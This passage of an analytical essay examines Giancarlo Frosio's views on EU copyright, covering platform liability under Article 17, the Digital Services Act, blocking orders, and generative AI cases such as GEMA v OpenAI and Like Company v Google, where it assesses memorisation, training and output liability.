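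Safe harbours also affect the price of licences. Spotify needs permission before it can offer a song, whereas YouTube could offer the same song because a user had uploaded it, and then negotiate with an owner whose only alternative was to keep sending notices. The music industry calls the resulting loss of income the "value gap". Article 17 strengthens owners' position in these negotiations. It also helps users, because a platform's licence covers their non-commercial uploads.

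Frosio replies that nobody has proved the value gap exists. In its own impact assessment, the Commission admitted that it lacked the data for a quantitative analysis. CREATe, where he once held a fellowship, also found that the evidence did not support the draft article, according to a case study for REF, the UK's national research assessment. He adds that a 2015 study for the Commission found no robust evidence that online infringement reduced sales. But that study made an exception for recent blockbuster films, estimating that every ten illegal viewings replaced four legal ones. The value gap is mainly about how much platforms pay for licences, so evidence about lost sales cannot disprove it.

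Both sides can cite YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021. Users disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID's claims, which suggests that most were correct or at least acceptable. But users won about 60% of those disputes, which means about 2.2 million claims were wrong. Nobody knows how many other users had a good case but didn't dispute the claim.

### The Court of Justice on Article 17

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the parts of Article 17 that require platforms to prevent infringing uploads. It argued that platforms could comply only by using filters, which would restrict free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (April 2022), the court agreed that large platforms have no practical alternative to filters and that this restricts expression. It still upheld Article 17 because the restriction protects copyright and comes with adequate safeguards.

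The most important safeguard is that platforms must not block lawful uploads. The court repeated that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Platforms also do not have to block an upload if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it is unlawful. A platform could therefore automatically block an unaltered copy of Dafra's commercial, but the parody should go online because the matching pictures are not enough to determine whether it is lawful.

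In this ruling, the court rejected the argument that Article 17 is incompatible with fundamental rights, but accepted much of Frosio's reasoning about filters. A practical objection remains, which is that a platform may have to pay the studio if it lets through a pirated film, but will seldom have to pay anyone if it blocks a parody. Frosio also complained, in the title of an Italian article he published that year, that the directive and the national laws under it leave fundamental rights hanging.

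National laws differ in how well they protect users. Germany requires platforms to keep some uploads online until a complaint has been decided, but only uploads that use less than half of a work and combine it with other material. A parody that redubs a whole commercial would not qualify. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), by the COMMUNIA association, the network's successor, finds gaps in how countries have implemented users' rights and only limited agreement on the exception for parody.

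### The Digital Services Act and blocking orders

Frosio's work on the DSA is more hopeful. In *Taking fundamental rights seriously in the Digital Services Act's platform liability regime*, Frosio and Geiger (2023) begin with the power platforms already have over speech. Facebook, for instance, had removed pictures of Michelangelo's *David* and a famous photograph of a girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam. They also warn that governments use this power by pressing companies to remove content that the state could not easily ban.

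Frosio and Geiger regard the DSA as a compromise between China's state control of online content and America's reliance on the market. The DSA keeps the safe harbours but places content moderation under public supervision. In a later abstract, they call this a "constitutionalisation" of internet governance, meaning that private companies that set rules for speech must respect rights much as a state does. Copyright for Creativity, which commissioned their 2020 study, also funded the 2023 article.

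The DSA addresses part of Frosio's earlier complaint, because users now have a right to be given reasons for a platform's decision and to appeal it. It does not reverse the shift he described, since platforms still make the first decision and usually the final one. Some scholars also doubt that it protects the monitoring ban well enough. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay argue in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union’s Digital Services Act* that the DSA contains vaguely worded exceptions and fits badly with earlier European case law.

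Safe harbours protect intermediaries from paying damages, but not from court orders. EU law lets copyright owners seek an injunction against an internet provider that has done nothing wrong, for example to make it block a pirate website. Frosio studied these orders with Oleksandr Bulayenko for the EU Intellectual Property Office in 2021, and compared three kinds in an article the same year. A static order covers a fixed list of addresses, a dynamic one also covers new addresses the site moves to, and a live one blocks illegal streams during an event such as a football match.

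Blocking orders avoid one of the faults Frosio finds in upload filters, because a judge considers the website before it is blocked. This advantage is smaller with dynamic and live orders, because copyright owners can often add new addresses without going back to the judge. Blocking a wrong address may also cut off lawful sites that share it.

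## Generative AI: training, outputs and who should answer for them

A company that trains an AI model copies a huge number of works, and the model sometimes reproduces parts of them in its outputs. Frosio wants copyright law to cover these outputs but not the training. He also thinks that a user who gets a model to reproduce a copyrighted text should be mainly responsible, an idea he takes from his work on platforms.

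### The text and data mining exception

A researcher might use text and data mining to search thousands of medical papers for links between a gene and a disease. The computer has to copy the papers first, so in the EU the researcher needs permission or a copyright exception.

In 2016 the European Commission proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining that covered only research organisations. Frosio, Geiger and Bulayenko reviewed the proposal for the European Parliament in 2018. They thought the exception too narrow and recommended letting anyone with lawful access to a work, including a business, mine it.

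The 2019 copyright directive went part of the way. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, describe its two exceptions:

- **Article 3** lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as museums, copy works for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out.
- **Article 4** lets anyone copy works that they can lawfully access, even for profit, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out, but for online works they must do so in a form that machines can read.

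A university can therefore mine a newspaper archive it subscribes to even if the newspaper objects, but a start-up cannot.

Lawmakers wrote these rules before the boom in generative AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 then required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, respect opt-outs under Article 4 and publish a summary of their training data. Frosio and his co-authors conclude that lawmakers meant the exception to cover AI training. They regret that the European Parliament never properly debated this choice. They also complain that Europe has no central register of opt-outs and no common technical standard, so developers cannot reliably tell which works they may not use.

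### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I decided GEMA's case against OpenAI. It concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei".

Frosio describes GEMA's tests in his post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. Its lawyers asked the older GPT-4 model simple questions, such as what the chorus of a named song was, and then asked for the next verse. With the newer GPT-4o, they also told the model that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics, switched off web search and repeated the questions from several accounts. Some answers contained whole choruses word for word, while others mixed correct lines with invented ones.

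OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers. The court nevertheless ruled against it on three points:

- **Memorisation.** A model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them. The headnotes that editors added to the published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), summarise the reason: the work has a physical form in the model, and people can perceive it indirectly. A court can establish this by comparing the original with the answer to a simple prompt.
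- **The exception.** The text and data mining exception does not cover memorisation, because keeping the lyrics in the model goes beyond analysing them.
- **Outputs.** The answers also infringed copyright, and OpenAI was responsible for them. According to Heuking (2025), a German law firm, the court reasoned that simple prompts were enough to extract the lyrics and that providers are responsible for how they design and train their models.

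OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final.

### Where Frosio finds copies

Frosio's main technical complaint is that lawyers treat training as a single act. He divides a model's life into five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Copies, on Frosio's account |
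|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The developer collects texts, cleans them and splits them into tokens, which are words or parts of words | Ordinary copies |
| Training | Computers process the texts repeatedly and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions | Temporary copies in memory |
| Finished model | The developer saves the weights | None, apart from rare memorised passages |
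| Use | The model answers a prompt one token at a time, sometimes after looking up documents | A copy if the answer is too close to a work; real copies in any index the system searches |
| Logs | The company records prompts and answers | Mostly short-lived copies |

Frosio thinks the court was wrong to draw a conclusion about the finished model from GEMA's evidence, which came from the use stage. He describes training as lossy compression, which permanently discards detail. In his account, the weights record which words tend to appear together but retain almost none of the actual wording. He therefore considers them closer to facts and statistics, which copyright does not protect, than to lyrics.

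Frosio regards memorisation as a defect that engineers can reduce. It mostly affects texts that appear many times in the training data, such as famous songs. He and his co-authors cite research in which removing duplicates cut word-for-word repetition about tenfold.

### Does the model contain the song?

If a model with web search switched off reproduces the chorus of "Atemlos" word for word when asked for it, its weights must hold enough information to reconstruct it. The question does not contain the chorus, and the chorus is too long for the match to be a coincidence.

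Frosio answers that nobody can open the weights and read a song in them. The same is true of an MP3 file, which is also lossy, yet an unauthorised MP3 of a song is plainly a copy. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges likened Suno's model to MP3 and JPEG files.

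Unlike an MP3 file, which produces the same song every time, a model may get the words right once and wrong the next time. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular chorus. But EU law defines reproduction as copying "by any means and in any form", so an objection based on format is weak.

Frosio has a better legal argument in the rule that an unrecognisable fragment does not infringe, which the EU Court of Justice applied to music sampling in *Pelham*. Nobody could recognise a song in a model's weights. However, the court considered what people would hear when the recording played, and the natural equivalent for a model is what people read in its output.

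The court therefore had the better argument about the nine songs. Frosio nearly concedes this when he says that nobody can recover works from the weights except in "pathological pockets of memorisation", because GEMA's evidence suggests that the nine songs were among these exceptions. His argument is much stronger for the many works that a model cannot repeat. His 2026 article discusses an experiment in which researchers needed thousands of prompts to extract text from the first Harry Potter novel, even though copies of the book are all over the web. An ordinary local news story is far less likely to survive training in a form that anyone could extract.

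Frosio also relies on *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which the English High Court held in November 2025 that an image generator's weights were not copies of Getty's photographs. A reader commented on his Kluwer Copyright Blog post that the British provision is worded differently, requiring a "copy", and that the judge limited her reasoning to certain image models. EU law uses the broader concept of reproduction, so *Getty* is weak authority for interpreting it.

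The facts also differed. GEMA had pages of lyrics from ChatGPT, whereas according to Bonadio and colleagues there was no evidence in *Getty* that the model or its outputs contained Getty's works. A judge could accept both results on the view that a model contains copies of the works it can repeat, and only those.

### Did the court condemn training?

In December 2025 Frosio wrote that the Munich court had based liability on "the mere act of training and model deployment". Open Future, a European think tank, reads the ruling more narrowly, as condemning only training that leads to memorisation.

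The judgment supports Open Future. In the passages that datenrecht.ch translates, the judges accept that language models generally fall within the scope of the text and data mining rules, but object that these lyrics remained in the model in reproducible form. Frosio's 2026 article also reports that the court applied the exception to part of the training process. He and his co-authors argue instead that the AI Act treats training as a whole, so a court should not split it into permitted and forbidden steps. They also think the Munich judges should have referred the question to the Court of Justice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges saw no need to do so because they considered the exception clearly inapplicable.

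Frosio's alarm makes more sense as a prediction about the ruling's effects. A developer cannot tell from a model's weights which works it has memorised, and can only test its answers. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk of memorisation but does not eliminate it. A cautious developer might therefore buy licences for any popular work, even though the law permits most of the training. GEMA wants this outcome, since it is seeking fees for both training and outputs.

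The Suno ruling went further than the OpenAI one. The court's order bars Suno from copying the songs in the United States to train a music generator (LG München I, 2026). But the court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing download restrictions. The European exception requires lawful access, so the ruling offers little guidance on developers who obtain works lawfully.

### The neutral tool

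In the second part of his Kluwer Copyright Blog post, Frosio calls ChatGPT a neutral tool that people use for homework, emails and code. He compares OpenAI to YouTube, which does not automatically infringe copyright when a user uploads a pirated film. He also borrows from American law, under which the direct infringer is the person whose deliberate act causes the copying, so a user who asks ChatGPT for lyrics would be the one making the copy.

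The comparison with YouTube fails because the material comes from a different source. The safe harbour for hosts protects companies that store what their users provide, as YouTube does with videos. When someone gives ChatGPT a song title and asks for the chorus, the lyrics come from training data that OpenAI collected. Frosio is more convincing when the user supplies the text. He says the prompts in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI often included several paragraphs of an article and an instruction to continue it.

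Making users responsible would also leave many copyright owners with nobody to sue. GEMA, for example, cannot see who asks a chatbot for lyrics at home. Press publishers would be even worse off, because their special right under the 2019 directive does not apply to private or non-commercial uses by individuals. If the reader who requests an article counts as the one copying it, the publisher may have no claim against anyone until it has notified the provider.

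Frosio would still hold providers liable for negligence if they failed to take reasonable care. He proposes that they should remove duplicates from their training data, filter prompts and outputs, respond to complaints and delete memorised passages once someone finds them. Bonadio and colleagues add that a provider should pay damages if its design systematically produces copies and it ignores obvious remedies. They would also hold a provider liable if it deliberately adapted a model to repeat protected works.

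Such duties would encourage providers to fix the problem without punishing them for every rare failure. But they rely on filters, which Frosio has spent years criticising on platforms. An output filter that blocks lyrics may also block a critic's lawful quotation, for the same reason that an upload filter blocks a parody. The output filter does less harm, because the critic can copy the line from elsewhere and still publish the review, whereas an upload filter stops the finished work from reaching its audience.

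### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice is considering similar questions in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise one of its articles, about a singer who wanted to put dolphins in Lake Balaton. Gemini produced a detailed summary, and the publisher sued.

Frosio, Geiger and four other scholars wrote a 2026 paper about this case. They point out that the article at issue appeared in July 2023, after the model's training data ended in February. Gemini had probably used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up web pages and bases its answer on them. The scholars argue that training does not reproduce works, that the exception would permit it anyway, that a summary in new words does not infringe, and that the user is responsible for any copying. These conclusions favour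 Google on all four questions before the court. Google funded the research project, although the scholars say they worked independently.

Other scholars read the law differently. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve reproduction and that chatbot answers may count as communicating a work to the public, which also requires permission.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, concludes in his opinion of 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026) that using works for training involves reproduction, contrary to Frosio's main argument. But he accepts Frosio's fallback argument. He considers that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, according to the press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He advises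 the judges not to decide this point, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

On outputs, Szpunar agrees that a chatbot is allowed to report the facts in an article. But it may infringe the publisher's right if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. This would give careful providers a defence, much as Frosio wants, without letting careless ones shift responsibility to their users.

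The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating in November. If they follow it, Frosio will get most of what he wants on training, but the court will have rejected much of his argument about neutral tools.

### Paying authors

Frosio opposes what he calls a "training tax" on every file a developer copies because he fears that only the largest companies could afford the licences. Instead, he would use a levy or a collective licence to charge high-earning AI services whose outputs demonstrably compete with human works. Collecting societies such as GEMA would distribute the money based on usage data. His 2026 article also calls for a binding duty to pay individual authors, because publishers might otherwise keep the licence fees.

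If a song generator earns €100 million a year and pays a 5% levy, collecting societies have €5 million to distribute. If the software repeats an existing chorus, the societies know whom to pay. But most generated songs compete with human songwriters without copying any particular one, and data on those songs does not identify whose work contributed. The societies could divide the money according to how often people play each human song, but most of it would go to established stars and little to composers who lost commissions to the software.

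The levy also needs a different justification from the rest of his argument. Copyright does not normally compensate songwriters when a rival writes a better song. If training is only learning, as Frosio maintains, an AI company that produces original songs owes songwriters nothing under ordinary copyright principles. Paying them has to be justified by fairness or by the value of keeping human authors in work.

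### Europe's competitiveness

Frosio accuses the Munich court of protecting a marginal market at the expense of European AI. He cites Commission figures that put venture capital investment in AI in 2023 at about $8 billion in the EU, $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. He also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which counted about forty leading models from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

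These figures show that Europe is behind, but they do not establish that copyright is the reason. They predate the ruling, and the EU had allowed commercial text and data mining, subject to opt-outs, since the 2019 directive. Frosio also mentions Europe's trouble in financing and expanding new companies. The defendant was American, and a European rival whose chatbot repeated the same lyrics would face the same rule. However, the ruling gives AI companies one reason to avoid Germany, because the injunction forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure there.

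He also plays down the harm to songwriters, since anyone can find these lyrics with a basic search. But some of the sites that show them are commercial, and a site that is free to readers may still pay for a licence. If people get the lyrics from a chatbot whose developer pays no licence fee, those sites lose visitors and have less reason to keep paying.

His concern about small developers is more persuasive. A company the size of OpenAI can negotiate with every major collecting society and publisher, while a start-up may not be able to afford even the lawyers to negotiate. Broad licensing requirements could therefore strengthen the American companies that European courts are trying to restrain.
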